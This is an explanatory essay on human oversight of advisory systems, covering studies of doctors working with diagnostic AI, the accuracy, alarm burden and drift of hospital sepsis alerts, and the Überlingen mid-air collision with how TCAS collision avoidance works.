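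Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 16% of a subset of those cases. In another, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, though the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the four co-authors have a financial interest in the answer, since Vinod Khosla invests in OpenAI and in the health company Curai, which Neal Khosla runs. The American Medical Association rejected the conclusion, and its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop".

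The strongest general evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

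Medicine has several examples of the second kind. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of their 50 physicians a language model. Those physicians had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the rest, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, used an AI that recognised all 100 cases of severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The five cardiologists did not diagnose the condition more often with its help.

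Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when a doctor and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Suppose the doctor keeps the shared answer whenever the two agree. The final answers then differ from the AI's only where the doctor overrules it. Each correct overruling gains a case and each mistaken one loses a case, so the pair beats the AI if more than half of the overrulings are correct. By the same reasoning, the pair beats the doctor alone if the doctor is right in more than half of the cases where they give way to the AI. Both conditions depend on how people handle disagreements, which the separate accuracy figures for the doctor and the AI don't measure.

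Three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined met the standard of beating both. The table shows two of those three, one that didn't meet the standard, and two non-medical tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Finding fractures on spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
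| Diagnosing growths in the bowel from video | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Classifying knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In all four of the failed clinical studies, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. When the doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. They lost more accuracy by rejecting the AI when it was right and they were wrong, which they did in 59% to 84% of such cases. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, which they call a "dominance trap", but the counts do not fit that explanation very well. All seven studies made doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have encouraged them to defend it. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found in 52 clinical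 studies that teams benefited more when doctors looked at the case and the AI's output together.

So people err in both directions, and Emanuel and his co-authors are probably right that a doctor with a veto often lowers average accuracy when the AI is clearly better. But the main reason for having a supervisor is to catch the AI's failures, which an average taken while the AI is working properly leaves out. In the heart-sound experiment, the participants' involvement lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the AI was 90% accurate and raised it by 58 when the AI was always wrong. If an AI were always in one of those two states, the doctor would raise average accuracy only if the AI was completely broken more than about 13% of the time, and no hospital should keep an adviser that fails that often. On these figures, an untrained veto is a poor way to protect against rare breakdowns.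 A hospital would do better to detect the breakdown by other means and return the work to doctors, provided they can still do it unaided.

The case for AI alone also rests mostly on simulated patients, as those making it acknowledge. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, warns against treating a better diagnostic process as better care. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, a language model improved how clinicians documented their diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed about as often as before. The same warning applies to studies that favour combining people and AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from doing so, but that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

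### What supervision needs to work as a safeguard

To supervise an AI, a doctor needs information that the AI's answer does not already depend on. Participants in the heart-sound study had little beyond the recording. A doctor at the bedside can ask about breathlessness or order an ultrasound scan, and a clear scan is a much better reason to overrule the AI than a second listen to the same sound. The traffic light in the nudge trial also supplied some outside information, to the extent that the three models' errors differed from ChatGPT's.

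Using such information takes time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check. Time alone is not enough, since the physicians in Qazi's first trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still did badly. But if a hospital buys an AI to save its doctors' time and also counts their review of every answer as a safeguard, that review probably depends on the same time the AI was meant to save. Carefully checking a random sample would take less time, and the hospital could more honestly call it a safeguard.

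Feedback on errors may be the most neglected of the three. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers during the task. The typical experiment had 30 cases in one session and no practice. When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. The uncertainty range for the first estimate includes zero, and no experiment in the set varied feedback alone, so this is a promising correlation. It makes sense, however, because a person who never learns the outcome cannot find out when an explanation is misleading.

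Such feedback is often slow in medicine, as in breast screening. Planting known AI errors in the normal workload, as suggested earlier for head scans, would speed up the feedback and give doctors practice. It would also measure how many errors they catch, though not very precisely. A doctor who catches 30 of 50 planted errors could have a true catch rate between about 46% and 72%.

Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect a decline, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose an adviser's accuracy falls from 96% to 90%, and each doctor learns the outcome of ten cases a week. A single doctor would see about one error a week instead of one every two or three weeks, an increase that is easy to dismiss as bad luck. A hospital that pooled the results of 50 doctors would see about 50 errors in the first week instead of the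 expected 20.

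## Hospital sepsis alerts: missed cases, false alarms and drift

Hundreds of American hospitals run sepsis alert software on nearly every adult they admit. The software reads the patient's electronic record every 15 or 20 minutes and combines age, pulse, blood tests and other entries into a risk score. When the score crosses a threshold, the software notifies a nurse or doctor, who examines the patient and decides whether to take blood cultures and start antibiotics.

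People want a sepsis alert to catch every case. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. A false alarm seems minor by comparison, since it takes a few minutes of a nurse's time.

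### Base rates and thresholds

Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis. An alert with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 16 of them and misses four, but it also flags 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis. Only 14% of its 114 alerts are correct, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it 49 to one.

The hospital could lower the threshold to catch the last four cases. The number of extra false alarms would depend on how much the scores of patients with and without sepsis overlap. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the figures above determine how far apart the curves are, and therefore how many more cases each lower threshold would catch and how many more false alarms it would raise.

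| Sensitivity | Cases caught | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 98 | |
| 90% | 18 | 196 | 49 |
| 95% | 19 | 310 | 114 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 569 | about 320 |

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff spend 16 hours on false alarms at the first threshold and 95 hours at the last. That leaves them less time to care for other patients, including some with sepsis.

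Alarm fatigue also leads staff to ignore alerts. If they act on 90% of alerts at the first threshold, they reach 14.4 of the 20 cases. If they act on only 70% at the 95% threshold, they reach 13.3, so the more sensitive alert helps fewer patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 paper, cites a large health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of its sepsis alerts in 2023. Some staff may have examined the patient without acknowledging the alert, but if the true response rate was near 13%, raising sensitivity by a few percentage points would have made almost no difference.

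### The first Epic model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The hypothetical alert above would have an AUROC of 0.93.

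In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The model flagged 18% of all stays, yet missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Its AUROC was 0.63.

Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they responded every time a score exceeded the threshold, they would have had to examine 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

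Most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged were already getting prompt treatment, and only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Including those without sepsis, the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is correct, but at a higher threshold the system would have missed even more than 67% of the cases. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

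Singh attributed the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way may learn to detect that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They measured the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. In the last test they kept only scores from before anyone had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician suspects sepsis.

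| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Some of the fall in performance may reflect how little information a record contains early in a hospital stay. But an alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis, and the model was no better than chance then. It provided poor redundancy because its inputs included the decisions of the clinicians it was supposed to back up.

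Results elsewhere varied widely but were also disappointing on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools studies covering 922,754 patients and reports an average AUROC of 0.65.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It trained this version to predict sepsis as defined clinically, by suspected infection and failing organs, rather than by billing records. It also switched to a more flexible type of model, which hospitals can now tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

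The researchers followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had just adopted the new version. To compare the systems, they chose the alert threshold at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
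| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. It also corrects the original's most serious weakness, because it lost little accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

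The table also shows the effect of the base rate. Oregon's false-alarm rate was three times MetroHealth's, yet a larger share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there. A hospital also cannot safely copy another's threshold. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

The true sensitivity was lower than 60%, because the calculation left out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis during that hour and so had no usable score beforehand. Counting them as misses lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

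Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at Mass General Brigham's hospitals, in Massachusetts, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. At one threshold, it caught 82% of sepsis cases with a false-alarm rate of 19%. In 1,000 patients, that means about 24 true alerts, 187 false alerts and five missed cases.

They also compared three official definitions of sepsis that researchers, quality inspectors and public health agencies use. The same 198,494 visits included 5,832 cases under the first definition, 2,366 under the second and 3,881 under the third. A hospital that promises to catch every case would therefore have to say which definition it means.

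False alarms are still a heavy burden. By Wong and colleagues' figures, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduces the total but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Their study was not designed to show whether the new version saves lives.

### Prompt responses at Johns Hopkins

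The best-known evidence that a sepsis alert might save lives comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. In one of two 2022 studies of its use at five hospitals, 2.1% of 469,419 patient visits involved sepsis, and TREWS flagged 82% of those cases. Per 1,000 visits, it gave about 17 true alerts and 50 false ones, and missed four cases. That is about half as many false alarms as in the hypothetical example, with nearly the same sensitivity.

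Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. They were less likely to respond promptly when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alarm fatigue. They also made mistakes, dismissing 29% of the alerts they evaluated promptly for patients who had sepsis and went on to need at least four days of antibiotics.

The other study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis. After statistical adjustment, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports these figures and notes that the study did not randomise how clinicians responded, so other differences between the patients could explain the result.

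Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a patient whose alert waits more than three hours may have a small or overwhelmed care team, which could raise the risk of death with or without an alert. Such patients may also have less clear cases. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins dismissed more alerts for patients who lacked the typical symptoms of sepsis or were severely ill in other ways.

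Suppose that 12% of patients with clear cases and 24% of patients with complicated cases die, and that prompt confirmation makes no difference to either rate. If 80% of the promptly confirmed cases are clear, but only 60% of the others are, the death rate will be 14.4% among the promptly confirmed cases and 16.8% among the others. Prompt confirmation would then appear to prevent one death in seven, although the difference comes entirely from the mix of cases.

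The researchers could adjust for such differences only if someone had recorded them. A causal effect is still plausible, because prompt confirmation was associated with antibiotics almost two hours earlier. But the study compared prompt and slow responses to the same alert. Measuring the benefit of installing TREWS would require comparing hospitals or wards with and without it.

A trial in Thailand made that kind of comparison with a different alert, randomly assigning groups of patients to the alert or to usual care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. This is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but faster treatment doesn't prove that fewer patients die. NIHR's *Digital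 Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among patients flagged by a digital alert in northwest London, but this figure comes from an evaluation of routine care, and some of the same doubts apply to it as to the TREWS result.

In May 2026, Bayesian Health, the company of TREWS researcher Suchi Saria, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its continuous sepsis monitor, the first AI system of its type to get clearance (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*).

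### Drift

A sepsis model can get worse without any change to its software. It is trained on past links between patient records and sepsis, and those links can change when the hospital admits different patients or staff record things differently. Engineers call this drift, or dataset shift.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI, which Singh chaired, switched off Epic's first model after nurses complained about its alarms. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that COVID-19 had made fever a less useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Many feverish patients now had a virus instead, and the model kept raising alarms about them.

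Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients flagged each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

They are more cautious than Finlayson and colleagues about the cause. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The cancellations alone could have raised the share of patients flagged but not the total number of alerts, so the new patients must have contributed too. Nobody measured the model's accuracy in those weeks, but even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong treatment for a patient with COVID-19, because staff had built their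 response around bacterial sepsis.

Most drift is less dramatic. Suppose a new form leaves the breathing rate blank unless a nurse fills it in, and the model treats a blank as normal. Some scores will fall and the alert will miss more cases, without any error message. Finlayson and colleagues list similar risks, such as a software update that changes the definition of an entry, a new set of diagnostic codes, or a change in payment that makes doctors record sepsis more often.

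Drift can also build up over years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model gave seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period and missed one more case, which a nurse would hardly notice.

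### How quickly safeguards detect drift

At Michigan, the nurses were the safeguard that worked, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The nurses could notice this failure because it produced extra alarms. If the model had issued too few alerts instead, they would have had much less reason to complain, and the heart-sound experiment suggests that clinicians are slow to notice when an adviser gets worse.

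The question might have come up sooner with a simple statistical check. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients flagged at the 24 hospitals averaged 9.0% and varied little. A common quality-control rule is to investigate any value more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means above 10.3%. The share reached 10.6% in the second week, so the rule would have triggered after about 14 days.

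The total number of alerts, however, looked normal in that second week because there were fewer patients, and it would not have crossed its own three-standard-deviation limit until the fourth week. These figures combine 24 hospitals. A single hospital's numbers fluctuate more, so it would need a higher limit and might detect the change later.

Hospitals can also monitor the data going into the model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes software that compares recent patients with earlier ones over a rolling 14-day window. It detected shifts from the pandemic and from changes in how often one hospital's doctors ordered certain blood tests. It did not detect a shift when two other hospitals upgraded a heart test. This kind of check can work before anyone knows which patients had sepsis, but it detects only changes in the data, so someone still has to find out whether the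 model has got worse.

Tracking outcomes answers that question directly, but can take much longer. A hospital needs about 110 sepsis cases to have a good chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Michigan had about 79 a week in the 2026 study, so it could collect enough in ten days, but would also need time to confirm the diagnoses. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study each had about two a week and would need a year.

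Outcome figures can also mislead. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert look correct. If no alert fires and clinicians also miss the sepsis, they may not place the orders, and the figures then leave out the case. Sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that orders prompted by alerts had little effect on the figures, but does not show how many cases were left out. A hospital could estimate that number by having doctors review the records of a random sample of patients who triggered no alert.

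These checks protect patients only once someone acts on the results. A hospital can act sooner if it decides in advance when to withdraw the model, for example if the share of patients flagged stays above the limit for two weeks in a row. On the pooled figures, that rule would have stopped the alerts after about three weeks, hardly sooner than the nurses' complaints did. Acting after a single week above the limit would have been faster but would also have led to more unnecessary withdrawals. Like the sepsis alert, a drift monitor can miss real problems and raise false alarms, and setting its threshold means trading one against the other.

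Withdrawing a sepsis model is safe only if staff have another way to screen patients. Before AI models, many hospitals used simple rules, such as checking for two or more abnormal results among temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell count. Nurses can apply such rules by hand, though Wong and colleagues note that the new version of Epic's model outperforms the rules. The four health systems in their 2026 study depended on the alerts so heavily that the researchers could not switch them off to test both versions silently.

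A fallback can also share the model's weakness. COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, so in April 2020 the old rules would probably have flagged many of the same patients as the model. A nurse who knew about the outbreak could allow for it, but someone would have had to revise the rules and the model.

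## The Überlingen collision: advisory systems in degraded operation

Hospital staff who lose their sepsis alert need to know that it is unavailable and what to do instead. Air traffic control in Zurich was running in a fallback mode on the night of 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. One was a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots.

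Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, found no technical fault in either aircraft, and both carried a working collision-avoidance system. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs how the other safeguards were lost in the half hour before the collision, and why this last one did not prevent it.

### What Zurich had lost

Swiss controllers managed this part of German airspace by agreement. Technicians had planned six hours of work that night to rearrange the control sectors. At 21:13 UTC (23:13 local time), they began switching the radar system to its fallback mode. The screens still showed every aircraft, but the visual conflict alert no longer worked. It normally warned the controller two minutes before two aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other at similar heights.

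At about 21:15 one of the two controllers on duty went to rest in a lounge out of earshot, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. At 21:23 the technicians switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. The remaining controller had refused this at first, but agreed after a colleague assured him that the lines would be back in about 15 minutes. The colleague also assured him that he could use the backup telephone, which had a fault that nobody had discovered.

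A delayed Airbus then approached the airport at Friedrichshafen. To guide it, the controller had to move to a second workstation with a different radio frequency and a radar screen at a different scale. He tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen on the faulty backup phone line.

The Tupolev's crew first called the controller at 21:30:11, flying at 36,000 feet. The Boeing had levelled off at the same height 21 seconds earlier. The aircraft were 64 nautical miles apart, and a routine instruction to descend, given by 21:33:49, would have kept them properly separated. The controller did not notice the conflict in time.

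| Safeguard | State that night | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Second controller | Resting | Both controllers, and managers knew of the practice |
| Visual conflict alert | Off | The controller did not realise |
| Audible conflict alert | Working, but sounded only once, 32 seconds before the collision | Nobody in the room heard it |
| Direct telephone lines | Off until 55 seconds before the collision | The controller knew they were off, but not that they were back; neighbouring centres knew neither |
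| Backup telephone | Faulty | The controller, once he tried to use it |
| Controllers in Karlsruhe | Saw the conflict but could not reach Zurich | Karlsruhe |

Karlsruhe's own alert went off more than two minutes before the collision, and its controllers tried 11 times to call Zurich. After the direct lines came back, four calls rang in Zurich, but the controller answered none of them, probably because nobody had told him the lines were working.

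A memo about the work mentioned the fallback mode but did not explain that this mode disabled the visual alert, and it did not mention the telephones. Neither controller had read the written instructions. A systems manager and a technical expert had stayed on that night and could have helped, but nobody had explained their roles to the controller, who took them for two more technicians.

An earlier incident had shown the risk of relying on one person. In May 2001 the same controller had allowed two aircraft to come too close while working a sector alone. The BFU saw no reason to doubt his general competence, but pointed out that on both occasions no second controller was there to catch a mistake.

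### How TCAS works

The last safeguard was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on each aircraft. TCAS is an advisory system that works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and successive replies show how fast the aircraft are closing. The time to closest approach is then roughly

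distance / closing speed.

TCAS recalculates the time to closest approach every second. At the altitude of these two aircraft, it issues a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look out, about 48 seconds before closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb or descend. The Tupolev and the Boeing were closing at about 710 knots. They received the traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision, when they were 9.94 nautical miles apart, and the resolution advisory 36 seconds before it, at 7.11 nautical miles.

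To choose a direction, TCAS predicts the vertical gap between the aircraft as they pass, both for a climb and for a descent. It aims for 300 to 700 feet, according to the FAA, and if both directions would achieve that, it gives priority to the one that does not take its aircraft through the other's altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The calculation assumes that each pilot starts to respond within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute.

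Each aircraft carries one TCAS unit, without the redundancy of systems that must meet the 10^-9 target. The rules at the time allowed an airliner to keep flying for up to ten days with a broken unit. This is reasonable for a last resort, provided the earlier safeguards are working.

### The last 50 seconds

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
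| 43 | The controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, as the Tupolev starts down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then places the Boeing on the Tupolev's right, when it is on the left |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS advice, but the controller does not hear them |
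| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

A copilot on the Tupolev's flight deck who had no assigned duties pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then interrupted the discussion with a second instruction, which seemed to confirm the captain's decision.

That decision was wrong, but the documents he had to work from were contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions and keeping a lookout as the most important means of avoiding collisions, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller came first. International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules left pilots to use their best judgement. None of the Tupolev's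 crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had, but their exercises never included a controller who contradicted it.

The controller did not know he was contradicting TCAS. The system did not send its advice to the ground, so he depended on a radio call from the pilots. The Boeing's copilot was away from his seat when the advice came, and the frequency was then busy. When the crew called, 23 seconds after the advice, the Airbus was calling on the other workstation. Zurich's radar picture also refreshed only every 12 seconds, and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

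Each aircraft descended about 1,100 feet in the last 36 seconds. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that TCAS would also have prevented it if both crews had followed its advice accurately.

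This differs from common-cause failure because both advisers detected the danger and gave advice that could have worked. The usual calculation for redundant alarms assumes that the pair fails only if both miss the danger, so it leaves out failures caused by conflicting advice. The two protection systems at Sizewell B cannot conflict in this way, since each can only shut the reactor down.

TCAS could also reverse its advice if a crew manoeuvred the wrong way. One condition was that the aircraft that had been higher was now more than 100 feet below the other. The Tupolev and the Boeing never met this condition because they descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within about 100 feet of each other in height. The designers had sensibly made reversals difficult, because pilots would lose trust in a system that kept changing its advice.

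### The risk ratio

Engineers express the safety benefit of TCAS as a risk ratio:

risk of collision with the system / risk of collision without it.

A ratio of 1 means no benefit, and 0 would mean that no collisions remained. *Airborne collision avoidance system* gives an estimate of a roughly fivefold reduction in risk for Europe, or a ratio of about 0.2. The numerator includes both collisions that the system fails to prevent and any that it causes. By the BFU's reasoning, Überlingen counts partly as a collision the system caused, because the controller's instruction would have worked without TCAS.

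ICAO's technical standard, Annex 10, limits the ratio in simulated encounters where the pilot of one aircraft follows the advice. The limit depends on the other aircraft.

| The other aircraft | Highest permitted risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Has the system, and its pilot follows the advice | 0.04 |
| Does not have the system | 0.18 |
| Has the system, but its pilot does not respond | 0.32 |

A pilot who ignores the advice can be at greater risk than one flying without the system. This is probably because the system coordinates its advice between the two aircraft, so the other aircraft moves in a direction chosen to suit a manoeuvre that the pilot is not making.

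These limits can be used to estimate how much compliance matters. Suppose that both aircraft have the system, that each pilot follows the advice with probability q, independently of the other, and that there is no benefit if neither does. The overall ratio is then

q² × 0.04 + 2q(1 − q) × 0.32 + (1 − q)².

| Share of pilots who follow the advice | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.07 |
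| 90% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.33 |

If one pilot in ten ignores the advice, the remaining risk is two and a half times what it would be with full compliance. This estimate may be optimistic, because it assumes that a pilot who ignores the advice stays on course, whereas the Tupolev's crew did the opposite of what TCAS advised.

### What changed afterwards

Three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else. ICAO's procedures now require this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, and they forbid pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

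Giving TCAS a fixed priority seems right, even though it takes judgement away from pilots when the machine might be wrong. The BFU argues that a pilot in this situation has no better information than TCAS. At night and at that closing speed, neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height or distance by eye until the last few seconds. A controller usually has a better overall view of the traffic, but in the last half minute TCAS has fresher data and, if both aircraft carry it, coordinates what they do. The priority protects people only if both crews know and obey it.

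Engineers had developed a change to the reversal logic before the accident. EUROCONTROL's simulations suggested that, with this change, TCAS would have reversed its advice at Überlingen and separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had responded. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) dates a later version of the proposal to 2004.

The result was TCAS version 7.1. The Flight Safety Foundation says its new logic handles a "vertical chase", in which two aircraft stay close in height because one of them manoeuvres against its advice. Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", which the FAA says makes it clearer that the pilot must reduce the rate of climb or descent. The European deadline for fitting it to all aircraft covered by the requirement was December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision, according to EUROCONTROL's *Overview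 of ACAS II* (2014).

Even with better software, TCAS depends on pilots following its advice. In 2007 James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory published radar data on how pilots around Boston had responded to TCAS advice to climb. Only 13% reacted as promptly and strongly as TCAS is designed for. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

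Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided there was no danger, and most resolution advisories do not come moments before a collision. The figures may therefore exaggerate how often pilots would disobey in a real emergency. But a pilot can identify the wrong aircraft, and the other crew may be relying on the coordinated manoeuvre.

Airlines can now use their own flight recordings to check whether pilots follow collision avoidance advisories. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, written with EUROCONTROL, describes how to compare an aircraft's vertical speed with the speed it would have reached after a standard pilot response. This comparison can reveal a training problem before an accident happens.

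Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, accepted criticism that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

### ACAS X, the successor

TCAS chooses its advice using rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer calculates in advance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that the table gives a penalty for each possible piece of advice, including no advice, in each situation the two aircraft might be in. The designers set a very high penalty for a collision and small penalties for alerts, so that the system does not disturb pilots unnecessarily.

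They treat the encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to several possible next situations with known probabilities. The cost of an action is

its immediate cost + the average cost of the situations that may follow, assuming the best choice in each.

The computer solves this by dynamic programming, starting at the end, where the aircraft have either collided or passed safely, and working backwards one step at a time.

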